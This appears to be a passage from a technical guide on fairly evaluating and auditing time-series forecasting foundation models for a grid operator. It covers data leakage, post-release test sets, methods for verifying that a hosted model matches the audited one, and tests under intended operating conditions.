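The size of the effect is less certain than those averages suggest. The two versions were trained on different corpora, so their scores may differ for reasons besides the leaked data. In three of the twelve comparisons for the large model, the version without leakage had errors of 118%, 118% and 169%, much worse than the small model's 71%, 71% and 91%. Those three results account for nearly two-thirds of the 34-point average, and they look more like a training failure than a benefit of leakage. In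 Meyer and colleagues' table, six pairs of results appear under two different datasets, probably because of a copying error, and one of those pairs includes the 118% figure. All three model sizes did slightly worse with leakage on medium-length forecasts of taxi traffic in Shenzhen.

In another case, a published benchmark tested Chronos on a Spanish electricity dataset that was in its pretraining corpus. Chronos had a percentage error of 4.9, compared with 8.1 for the best model that was not a time-series foundation model. Some of that lead may be real skill, because the benchmark compared Chronos with a different kind of model, not with a copy of Chronos that hadn't been trained on the dataset. Direct leakage sometimes makes a model look much better than it is, but there is no standard correction that an operator can subtract from a published score.

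### Testing on data from after release

Meyer and colleagues propose two requirements for a fair test. Developers should be free to train on anything, so the test designer has to supply data that no training corpus could contain. Every test observation should also be more recent than the latest training data of any model in the comparison. Developers often don't disclose when their training data ends, but a model's release date is a safe substitute because its training data must be older than that.

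The grid operator can use load from the winter of 2025–26 as a clean test of Chronos-2, which Amazon released in October 2025, provided that the operator runs the weights file from that release. The same winter is not a safe test of Timestral, which came out a year later and may have been trained on that data.

*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) applied this design to 13 forecasting methods. Four were classical statistical methods, three were machine learning models trained separately on each dataset, and six were pretrained models: Chronos-2, two versions of Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.5, TimesFM-3 and Moirai-2. The forecasts began on 1 January 2026 and covered seven groups of time series from five domains.

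Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that all six pretrained models came out before that date. This is wrong for TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, according to Jain and Sen's *TimesFM-3* (2026). The model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, gives cutoffs of November 2023 for the Wikipedia data and the end of 2022 for the search data. The test is therefore probably independent of TimesFM-3's pretraining data too, but this conclusion relies on the developer's statement. Leaving out TimesFM-3 would barely change the main results, because TimesFM-2.5 scored almost the same.

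The table gives the lowest average MASE in each class of forecaster.

| Group | Series | Test length | Pretrained | Classical | Trained on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 14 days | 0.689 | 0.928 | 0.870 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 13 weeks | 1.073 | 1.499 | 1.202 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 8 months | 0.620 | 0.746 | 0.786 |
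| Weather, hourly | 300 | 48 hours | 1.043 | 1.191 | 1.093 |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 48 hours | 0.895 | 1.024 | 0.903 |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 48 hours | 1.155 | 1.045 | 1.227 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 14 days | 2.390 | 2.405 | 2.539 |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi based their verdicts on ranks because one unusual series can distort an average MASE. They ranked the 13 forecasters on every series, averaged the ranks within each group and tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. Pretrained models won five groups. On electricity, Theta, a simple statistical method that combines a trend with a smoothed average of recent values, ranked first. Six other models were statistically tied with it, so the result is a lack of evidence for a pretrained advantage, as the researchers say. On exchange rates, the test found no difference among the methods, including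 the seasonal naive forecast.

The electricity result also calls for caution because each group had a single starting date, so the hourly tests covered only 1 and 2 January. Two unusual days in one country, one of them a public holiday, are weak evidence about ordinary winter load. The same limit applies to the interval results, but they are worrying enough to check because the pretrained models' 80% intervals contained only 62% to 69% of the electricity outcomes, compared with 86% for Theta's.

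### Does familiarity explain the largest gains?

The pretrained models' biggest lead was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best of them had a MASE 28% lower than that of the best classical method. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first checked whether properties of the series explained this lead. Strong seasonality did not, because the Wikipedia series had almost none at the period tested. Irregularity did not either, because exchange rates were just as irregular and the pretrained models did no better on them than classical methods.

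The researchers then tested whether familiarity with a data source helps. Wikipedia page views make up most of TimesFM's training data, so if familiarity helps, the two TimesFM models should beat the three Chronos models by more on Wikipedia series than on others. They ranked the six pretrained models on every series and compared the two families' average ranks. The gap was −0.53 on the 1,500 Wikipedia series and −0.09 on the other 754, where a negative gap favours TimesFM. An audit such as the one by Li and colleagues could not reveal this effect, because it would correctly find none of the test data in any corpus.

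The effect is small. In a random pair of one Wikipedia series and one other series, TimesFM does better relative to Chronos on the Wikipedia series only about 56% of the time. The reported probability that chance would produce the difference is below 1 in 100,000, but that calculation treats the series as independent. They all start on the same date, and series for pages about the same news event rise and fall together, so the true uncertainty is larger.

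The 28% lead is also partly due to the researchers giving the classical methods no yearly cycle on weekly data, because fitting one was too slow. Against the best model trained on each dataset, the lead shrinks to 11% on weekly page views and is 21% on daily ones. Both are still larger than the 5% lead on weather and the 1% lead on air quality, so the pattern remains but is weaker.

TimesFM and Chronos both had Wikipedia data in their pretraining corpora, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe TimesFM as the model that had it. *Chronos* (2024) lists daily views of 100,000 Wikipedia articles from 2007 to 2022 among its pretraining data, and Ansari and colleagues list hourly, daily and weekly views for Chronos-2. The original Chronos had about 274 million daily values, while Das and colleagues report 115 billion for TimesFM, about 420 times as many. Volume is only a rough guide to exposure,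 because developers decide how often to draw from each dataset. The claim therefore has to be that more Wikipedia data helps, which is harder to establish than a difference between some and none.

TimesFM-2.5 came out a month before Chronos-2, and comparing the two gives mixed evidence for the familiarity account. Among all 13 forecasters, TimesFM-2.5's average rank was better than Chronos-2's by 0.65 on daily page views and 0.33 on weekly ones, while Chronos-2's was better by 0.69 on weather. Those results fit the account, but the two models were level on monthly page views. Familiarity should have helped TimesFM most there, because Chronos-2's corpus lists no monthly Wikipedia data and the first TimesFM's had 63 million monthly series.

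Model design is another possible explanation. The researchers argue that the difficulty of a series cancels out when every model forecasts the same one. This holds for difficulty in general, but one design may handle sudden spikes better than another. Weather data is smooth, air quality data is spiky and page views are spikier still. TimesFM-2.5 did better relative to Chronos-2 as the series became spikier, at least until the monthly data, so spikiness could explain that order just as well as familiarity does.

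Familiarity also fails to predict the results for weather and electricity. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) reports that TimesFM-2.5's corpus includes GIFT-Eval-Pretrain, a large public collection. According to *FlowState* (2025), that collection includes 1.8 million series of building energy use and 2 billion values from ERA5, the source of the weather test. Yet the pretrained models had only a modest lead on weather and none on electricity. Familiarity could still matter, since weather may leave little for a pretrained model to add, and a building's consumption may differ from a national grid's. Both explanations are reasonable, but if the second is right, a grid operator learns very little from knowing that a model was trained on energy data.

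A decisive experiment would be to train the same model twice, with and without Wikipedia, and test both versions on later page views. The closest existing results are mixed. Ansari and colleagues trained a version of Chronos-2 on synthetic data alone. It was slightly behind the full model on two benchmarks and further behind on a third, which suggests that real data of any kind adds only a little on average. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* evaluates models pretrained only on proprietary and synthetic data, to rule out leakage. On 15 public competition datasets, statistical methods and combinations of them beat these foundation models by more than 20% in MASE.

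Familiarity plausibly explains part of the Wikipedia gains, though Moghadasi and Ghaderi call it an association, not a demonstrated mechanism. Their more general point doesn't depend on this explanation. Testing on data from a later date cannot show how a model would perform on a kind of series that its pretraining corpus lacked.

### Errors before and after a knowledge cutoff

Comparing a model's error on data from before and after its training ended can also reveal leakage. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduce TimesX, a benchmark that pairs time series with written background such as news events. They tested four models, two of them language models, on 120 weekly series of Google search interest and split the results at June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of both language models.

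| Model | Type | MASE before June 2024 | MASE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Language model | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model | 0.606 | 0.681 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | TSFM | 0.563 | 0.573 |
| Moirai-2.0 | TSFM | 0.691 | 0.696 |

The language models' errors rose by about 13% after the cutoff, while those of the two time-series foundation models (TSFMs) rose by less than 2%. The TSFMs serve as a control, because all four models should have done worse if the later period had been harder to forecast. The language models' training data probably contained information about the earlier period. They may have memorised the search figures (direct leakage) or been trained on text about the events that drove them (indirect leakage), and the test can't distinguish between the two. Gemini was more accurate than TimesFM-2.5 before the cutoff but less accurate after it.

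The stable TSFM scores fit Liu and colleagues' statement that neither TSFM had training data from either test period. They do not rule out an effect of familiarity, which would help equally before and after the cutoff. TimesFM-2.5 trained on earlier Google search data, and its error was about 18% lower than Moirai-2.0's in both periods. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test on daily Wikipedia views, its error was 7% lower. The larger gap on search data gives the familiarity explanation some independent support, although the models also differ in design, and three of the people behind TimesX helped develop TimesFM.

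### Recall residualisation

*Recall Residualisation* proposes a statistical correction for language models that can be used when no later data is available. For each month, the tester asks the model for a forecast signal and, separately, for the actual value from memory. The tester then removes the part of the forecast that the recalled values can explain and measures how well the remainder matches the actual values.

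In the version that uses ordinary linear regression, let $s$ be the forecast signal, $r$ the recalled value and $y$ the true value, and let $\rho_{sy}$ be the correlation between $s$ and $y$, and so on. The correlation that remains is

$$\rho_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\rho_{sy} - \rho_{sr}\,\rho_{ry}}{\sqrt{1-\rho_{sr}^2}}.$$

Suppose the forecasts correlate 0.80 with the truth, the recalled values correlate 0.90 with the truth, and the two correlate 0.85 with each other. The numerator is 0.80 − 0.765 = 0.035 and the denominator is 0.53. The remaining correlation is about 0.07, so almost all of the apparent skill disappears once recall is accounted for.

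The researchers tested the method on five language models and four public benchmarks, on subjects such as stock-market factors, economic indicators and climate indices. Apparent correlations as high as 0.93 fell to 0.17 or less. In 19 of the 20 model-benchmark combinations, the method attributed at least 97% of the apparent skill to recall.

The correction assumes that the model's answers about the past come only from memory. A model that has not memorised a value may instead estimate it with the same ability that it uses to forecast, and the regression would then remove real skill as if it were contamination. The correction can also leave some contamination in the result, either because the model does not output a memorised figure that still influences its forecasts, or because memory affects the forecasts in a way that a straight line does not capture. Checking the accuracy of the recalled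 values helps with the first problem, because near-exact figures are unlikely to be guesses.

The method can't be applied to most TSFMs, because they take numbers as input and cannot be used to answer questions about March 2020. The researchers found that TSFMs forecast the same months about as well as a rule that predicts each value using only the previous one. They conclude that the contamination works through dates and names in text. That conclusion is reasonable for those benchmarks, but the Moirai comparison suggests that a TSFM can also benefit from leaked data when its only input is the preceding numbers.

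### Live and rolling evaluation

A test on post-release data can still be unreliable if the tester already knows the outcomes. The tester might try several settings and report the best, or a supplier might update a hosted model between the event and the test. A live evaluation prevents both by recording each forecast before the outcome exists. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a public platform that works this way and has run for a year on energy series. Impermanent is a similar benchmark that uses activity on the software site GitHub. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) also argues for continuous renewal, because new series keep appearing at no extra cost.

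*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) tests forecasts of the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic zones in two ways, which it keeps separate. The main test uses hours after the release of Timestral and Chronos-2, but the researchers produced those forecasts after the outcomes were known. They also keep a prospective log, in which a scheduled program forecasts the 96 hours starting at midnight each day. The program runs a few hours after midnight, so a few of the target hours have already passed, but the model receives no data from them.

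Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study did not use rolling evaluation, which repeats a test from many starting dates. The grid operator could freeze the weights and forecast the next day's load every morning from December to February while its existing system continues to set reserves. That would produce about 2,160 hourly forecasts. They would provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts, because errors in neighbouring hours tend to be correlated, and a five-day cold spell is closer to one observation than to 120.

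A live test of winter performance takes a whole winter, and that winter may be mild. Qiao and colleagues also warn that strong dependence over time can leak information even between separate periods. Some of this leakage is legitimate in forecasting, because the operator would also know December's load when forecasting January's. A live test that starts the day after release may still overstate a model's performance, because conditions will be more like those at the end of its training corpus than they will be two years later.

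### When familiarity is a defect

Results on test data that resembles a model's pretraining corpus are a misleading guide to how the model performs in general. Suppose a benchmark has eight web-traffic tasks and two electricity tasks. Model A beats model B by 20% on web traffic, because its corpus contained a lot of web-traffic data, and loses by 5% on electricity. Model A's average lead is 15%, so a grid operator that relied on the average would choose the worse model for electricity. Similarly, a regulator that wants to approve a model for every utility in a country needs results from domains or regions that the corpus lacked, and it can identify them only if the developer discloses the corpus.

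For a single operator, a model's familiarity with similar grids may be an advantage. If the model forecasts the operator's load well because it trained on many such grids, that benefit will continue in service, unlike the benefit of having trained on last winter's data. The operator has no reason to prefer an equally accurate model without that experience.

The benefit lasts only while the load keeps resembling the corpus. Data centres, heat pumps and rooftop solar can all change the daily pattern, and a model trained on the old pattern from thousands of grids may adapt slowly. Training on ordinary winters also gives little indication of how well the model will forecast load during a storm unlike any in the corpus. The Danish result suggests that a corpus full of energy data doesn't guarantee an advantage even on ordinary load, so the operator should compare the model with a method that needs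 little compute, such as Theta, using its own load data recorded after the model's release.

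## Checking that the model in service is the one that was audited

To check the identity claim, an auditor first has to decide how close a match to require. "The same model" can mean three things:

- same weights: every number in the weights file is identical
- same computation: the software takes the raw input through the same steps, at the same numerical precision, to the output
- same distribution of outputs: for any input, each possible output is as likely as before.

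Some time-series foundation models (TSFMs), including Timestral, output quantiles directly instead of drawing random samples. For these models, producing the same distribution means producing the same quantiles from the same history, apart from rounding.

Several routine changes can break one or more of these. Quantisation, for example, stores each weight in fewer bits (often 4 instead of 16) to save memory.

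| Change | Weights | Computation | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Different | Different | Usually close, sometimes clearly different |
| Library update | Same | May differ | Usually the same apart from rounding, unless the update brings a bug or a new default |
| Changed preprocessing | Same | Different | Different for the inputs it affects |
| Silent vendor update | Unknown | Unknown | Anything from no visible change to a different model |

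### Hashes and signatures

A matching hash confirms that a downloaded model's weights are the expected ones, and a digital signature also identifies the publisher. Under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) standard, the publisher lists the hash of every file in the release and signs the list, which can cover configuration files and datasets as well as weights. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue this way, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the same step at Google's Kaggle. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* also describes a public log of signing events that anyone can use to check a signature.

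A valid signature on a model's files covers neither the library that reads them nor the operator's own code for preparing data. It also does not show that the running program loaded those files.

A toy forecasting model has a single weight, 0.8. The software rescales the history by its mean and spread, multiplies the last rescaled reading by 0.8 and converts the result back to gigawatts. The last five hourly loads are 28, 29, missing, 31 and 32 GW. The audited software fills the gap by interpolation, but after a library update it fills gaps with zero.

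| Step | Audited software | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Value used for the missing hour | 30 | 0 |
| Mean | 30 | 24 |
| Spread | 1.41 | 12.08 |
| Last reading, rescaled | 1.41 | 0.66 |
| Multiplied by the weight, 0.8 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| Forecast (GW) | 31.6 | 30.4 |

The forecast drops by 1,200 MW even though the hash of the weights file is the same in both columns. One bad value matters much less in a realistic history of 2,048 readings, but filling 20 missing readings with zeros would still lower a mean of 30,000 MW by about 290 MW and raise a spread of 3,000 MW to about 4,200 MW. A model that sets its intervals in proportion to the spread would then make them 40% wider. An operator should therefore hash the preprocessing code and libraries as well as the weights, and test all three together.

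### Quantised copies

Publishers usually sign the full-precision weights, but many users download a smaller quantised copy that somebody else made. The maker can sign the copy, which shows who made it but not that it came from the original weights. To confirm that the copy came from those weights, an auditor has to repeat the quantisation and get exactly the same file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised language models. None recorded all the settings needed to repeat the quantisation. They tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories and succeeded with only one using the published information. They reproduced seven after working out two missing details: how many bits each part of the model received, and a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it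 multiplies and then adds. Two honest people can therefore quantise the same weights and get files with different hashes.

An auditor could instead accept small differences between the files. Liu and Tsai's test distinguished random tampering from legitimate differences once the tampering affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but it did not detect a targeted edit.

A grid operator can often avoid quantising the model, because many TSFMs are small enough to run at full precision. A device maker with little memory to spare may have to quantise. If so, it should have the auditor test the quantised file and record that file's hash, since test results for the original don't automatically apply to the quantised version.

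### Comparing the outputs of hosted models

*Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), treats the identity check as a two-sample test. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the hosted model and a trusted copy, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

Their measure uses a function $k$ that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the trusted copy and $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the hosted model, the distance between the two is

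$$\text{MMD} = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2\,E[k(y,z)].$$

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree in 12 positions on average, two from the hosted model agree in 14, and one from each agree in 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the distributions were the same, the three averages would be equal and the distance would be zero. To decide whether a distance is too large to be due to chance, the researchers recompute it many times on pairs of samples that both come from the trusted copy.

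In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, at a 5% false-alarm rate. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint passed if it matched Meta's released weights at either precision, and 11 of the 31 (35%) failed. One version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model. The test does not identify the cause, which could be quantisation, a wrong setting or a bug. Liang co-founded one of the nine providers, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers did not share the results with any provider before publication.

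Later work has found higher failure rates among sellers with more reason to cheat. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of well-known language models, using a fingerprinting tool that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. Of 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. On endpoints whose true model the researchers knew, the tool missed 5% of substitutions and Gao and colleagues' test missed 18.67%, so passing either test does not prove a model's identity.

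The same audit shows that a hospital could confirm a model's identity and still miss a large drop in its accuracy. The fingerprint matched Gemini-2.5-flash on all three resellers, but accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own interface. The researchers could not establish why.

### Partial substitution

A provider can answer most requests with the advertised model and send the rest to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this as a way to defeat an audit, along with recognising test questions and using the advertised model only for those.

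Honest providers make partial substitution harder to detect, because they choose different sampling settings and system prompts without documenting them. An audit has to tolerate all of these. *API-TAIL* (2026) starts from the observation that a changed setting tends to shift every answer a little, while a substitute model produces a few answers that look very odd under the claimed model. The auditor runs a local copy of the claimed model and scores each answer by

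$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

where $s_t$ is how surprising token $t$ is to the local copy (the negative log of its probability), $H_t$ is the surprise expected at that point and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. The auditor next finds the sampling temperature, a setting for randomness, that brings the scores closest to zero overall. This removes most of the shift due to settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than legitimate settings would normally produce.

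With 200 requests, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to tolerate the same range of settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions it was tried on.

*API-TAIL* failed on the closest substitute, the previous release of a Qwen model served from its developer's own platform. When that release answered 10% of ordinary requests, *API-TAIL* never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. When the share was 25%, it detected the substitution 7% of the time with 200 requests. The same release was much easier to detect when it came from another provider. A vendor that quietly moves some traffic between neighbouring versions may therefore go unnoticed.

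### Monitoring for silent updates

The operator may care less about which model a vendor serves than about whether it has changed since the audit. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a test of whether the model's parameters are the same on two dates, and applies the test to live services.

The largest monitoring record comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities of the first token of each reply. In laboratory tests, averages of these log probabilities could reveal a single step of fine-tuning. On the live endpoints, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, but had no way to confirm any of the changes. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, and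 one of them said it makes changes regularly.

That is 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, a hosted model has about a one-in-four chance of changing during a four-month winter. The rate for forecasting services could be quite different, and nobody appears to have measured it.

In one case the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the tokeniser, the software that converts between text and tokens. As in the missing-value example, the network's calculation apparently stayed the same while the software around it changed.

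### Why identical requests give different outputs

The simplest check would be to resend an old request and look for an identical answer. This often fails even when the model is unchanged and random sampling is off, because computers round after each arithmetic step and the order of addition can therefore affect the result. A forum post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives the example of $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$, which a computer evaluates as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

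On a hosted model, the order usually changes because the server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the processor splits up its sums. The company Thinking Machines, in an analysis quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, identifies varying batch size as the main cause and notes that it affects ordinary processors as well as GPUs.

A language model can magnify these tiny differences. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and every later token depends on which one is chosen. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times with sampling off and got 80 different answers. A TSFM that computes all its quantiles in one pass doesn't choose tokens one after another, so rounding should normally move its forecasts only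 slightly.

Engineers can remove the noise, though doing so has drawbacks. On fixed hardware and software, special routines can make the result independent of batch size. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) uses 8-bit numbers with scales that are powers of two, so different GPU programs must produce identical bits except in known cases such as overflow. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces arithmetic that rounds with integer arithmetic, repeats each calculation and hashes the output. The integer version can differ slightly from the original model, so an auditor should test the integer version.

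### Setting a tolerance

Where exact agreement is impossible, the verifier has to decide how much disagreement to accept. In the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, the provider and the verifier share the random seed used for sampling:

1. The verifier feeds the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it.
2. At each position, the verifier works out which token it would have chosen with the same seed, and how far the provider's token fell short of it.
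3. The verifier caps extreme gaps and averages them over many tokens.
4. It compares the average with those from honest runs on approved hardware, and flags the provider if the average is too high.

In symbols, let $\ell_i$ be the network's raw score for token $i$, $g_i$ the random number that the seed assigns to it and $T$ the temperature. If the verifier would choose $\hat t$ and the provider reported $t^*$, the gap is

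$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

The score is zero when the two tokens match, which happened more than 98% of the time in runs of the unaltered model. With 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit quantised models from unaltered ones almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999). A subtler change, storing the model's working memory at 8-bit precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With sampling off, the check needs no seed, so a customer can run it on any hosted open-weight model.

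*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), a paper on detecting hardware faults, makes the general point that a threshold can't be set below the level that sound hardware regularly reaches. Approving a wider range of hardware raises that level. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled two GPU types for one Qwen model, their standard score could no longer reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, although another way of combining the gaps could.

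They also found that one widely used software library, running the correct weights, differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit memory change did. They left it out of the honest group for their main results. They could not have made that decision with statistics alone, because it depends on whether the user considers the library's behaviour acceptable. A grid operator faces the same choice, and regulators' rules on model changes may limit its options.

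A provider can also supply a cryptographic proof of each answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that works for models of up to 70 billion parameters, but it proves only a sample of the layers and can miss errors in the rest. Secure hardware is faster, but the provider has to adopt it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee computational integrity, meaning that the output came from running the stated program on the stated input. The guarantee would still hold if other software had already replaced a missing reading with zero, even though the forecast would be wrong.

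### Checking a hosted forecasting model

These methods were developed for language models, but forecasting models should be easier to check. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached returned log probabilities, whereas every forecasting service returns numbers. A model that outputs quantiles might return 21 values for each future hour.

Suppose the operator saves 1,000 load histories and their forecasts during the audit, including difficult cases such as missing readings, clock changes and the coldest days on record. Reruns of the unchanged model differ by at most 0.2 MW, so the operator sets the tolerance at 1 MW. It then mixes some of the saved histories into its daily requests and investigates any forecast that differs from the saved one by more than the tolerance. A 5 MW difference would hardly affect a 1,500 MW reserve, but it would show that something had changed,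 and the same change could matter much more in a storm.

If a substitute model answers a tenth of requests at random and its forecasts always fall outside the tolerance, the chance that none of $n$ saved histories reaches it is $0.9^n$, which is below 1% when $n = 44$. A vendor that recognised the saved histories could still evade the check by sending them to the original model. The operator can prevent this with an open-weight model by running its own copy and comparing its forecasts with the vendor's on new histories. It has no copy of a closed model, so a contract that requires notice of changes matters more there.

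### Was the model built from another one?

A supplier may fine-tune someone else's model, rename it and disclose only the data it added. The new model keeps much of what the original learned. If a supplier built its product on Lag-Llama, for instance, the Australian Electricity Demand dataset would not be a fair test of the product, because Lag-Llama's developers included it in pretraining. The supplier's list could be accurate and still omit that dataset.

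An auditor who has both sets of weights can compare them directly to check whether the models share an origin. Light fine-tuning changes a model's weights very little. Chauvin and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a Qwen model with about half a billion parameters for 256 small steps, and the total distance between the old and new weights was only 0.0035. Two models that started from separate random weights would be much farther apart.

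Heavier training blurs the resemblance, but a permutation test can still detect it. The units inside a neural network have no natural order, so unit 17 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 17 in another that began from different random weights. The auditor measures how well the two models' units match in their actual order, then shuffles one model's units 999 times, measuring the match after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the actual order has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the best match. The test works for models with the same layout. A supplier could hide the link by reordering the units, which leaves the forecasts unchanged, so an auditor would first try to pair up similar units. A match doesn't establish which model came first, or whether both came from a third.

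For a hosted model, the auditor has only the outputs, which are much weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 language models and found that models from the same family usually produced similar text, whatever their size. But some generations of OpenAI's GPT models were far apart, and the researchers suggest that similarity reflects training data. If so, two TSFMs trained separately on the same public collections might also produce similar forecasts, and an auditor could mistake one for a copy of the other. That mistake may do little harm when the auditor is choosing fair test data, because whether the model is a copy or was trained separately on similar data, the auditor has reason to ask what training data the two models share.

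## Testing forecasts in the intended conditions of use

Even with a fair test period and the right weights file, a test is of little use to the grid operator if it leaves out important operating conditions. A model can forecast a mild spring very well and then fail on the first severely cold evening. The operator therefore has to describe the operating domain before choosing tests that cover it.

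Engineers in aviation and driving call this description the operational design domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains that it covers both the range of each parameter, such as an aircraft's altitude, and how the parameters affect each other, such as the influence of weather on landing speed. For the operator, the ranges might be temperatures from −20°C to 38°C and wind speeds up to 100 km/h. The relationships between parameters matter because the hardest conditions are often combinations. A test set could include very cold days, windless days and working days, but no very cold, windless working day.

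Experts usually write the description by hand. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving it from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition $i$ has an affinity $\alpha_i(x)$ with a new condition $x$, which is near 1 if the two are alike and near 0 if they are not. The total affinity is

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big).$$

If two past evenings have affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 with tomorrow evening and no others resemble it, the total is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. The operator counts tomorrow evening as inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold set on held-out data. This would show which combinations the operator's records cover, but not which ones the pretraining corpus covered. A domain built only from past data would also exclude a record cold spell. The operator has to plan for such cases, so experts still need to add them.

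The operator can then turn the domain into test conditions.

| Part of the domain | Example of a test condition |
|---|---|
| Horizon | Forecasts issued at 10 a.m. for every hour of the next day, 14 to 38 hours ahead |
| Season | December to February, scored separately from the rest of the year |
| Sensor gaps | The same days with six hours of readings missing, and with a tenth of readings missing at random |
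| Extremes | The coldest 1% of days, and days colder than any in the history given to the model |
| Changes of regime | The weeks after a large data centre connects to the grid |

### Rolling-origin testing

The standard way to run such a test is rolling evaluation, in which each starting point is called an origin:

1. The tester picks an origin, such as 10 a.m. on 1 December, and gives the model only the data available at that moment.
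2. The model forecasts the next day, and the tester stores every quantile.
3. The tester moves the origin forward by a day and repeats this until the end of the period.
4. A baseline method forecasts from the same origins with the same information.
5. The tester scores both by horizon and by condition, as well as overall.

If the model uses temperature as a covariate, it should be tested with the temperature forecast issued on the morning of the prediction, not the temperature that later occurred. Otherwise the test will overstate the accuracy of a model such as Chronos-2, whose lead in load forecasting shrank as weather forecasts got noisier.

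The baseline needs as much care as the model. Hyndman advises organisations to check first that the statistical methods are well implemented, citing Christoph Bergmeir's finding that papers on foundation models often tune these methods poorly or don't average several of them. ARIMA, Theta and simple combinations of them also need little computing power, run fast and are easy to explain, so a small gain in accuracy may not justify replacing them. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in recent benchmarks, time series foundation models are competitive but do not beat finely tuned task-specific models, and do worse than statistical methods on irregular series.

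### Electricity prices and the limits of an average

Pan and Ezzat (2026), in *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested four time series foundation models on day-ahead prices, alongside ten general-purpose methods and three designed for electricity prices. They used two datasets because of the risk of contamination. The first came from a well-known 2014 forecasting competition. They collected the second themselves and tested on data from 2025, which is later than any real pretraining data disclosed by the developers of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. Chronos-2 was released in October 2025, after most of the test period, so the evidence that it was not trained on the test data is Amazon's own account.

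On the competition data, the best TSFM, Toto, would have finished eighth, but it fell behind two other TSFMs on the 2025 data. Pan and Ezzat mention different market conditions as one possible reason, and say that the drop shows why testers should take contamination seriously.

They also separated ordinary hours from price spikes, which they defined as the hours with the lowest 5% and highest 5% of prices in the test year. The table gives mean absolute errors for 2025. The covariates were load, solar output, and gas and fuel prices.

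| Method | All hours | Ordinary hours | Spike hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 with covariates | 4.105 | 3.706 | 7.693 |
| Chronos-2 without covariates | 4.698 | 4.165 | 9.495 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with covariates | 4.982 | 4.511 | 9.227 |
| TimesFM-2.5 without covariates | 4.972 | 4.334 | 10.709 |
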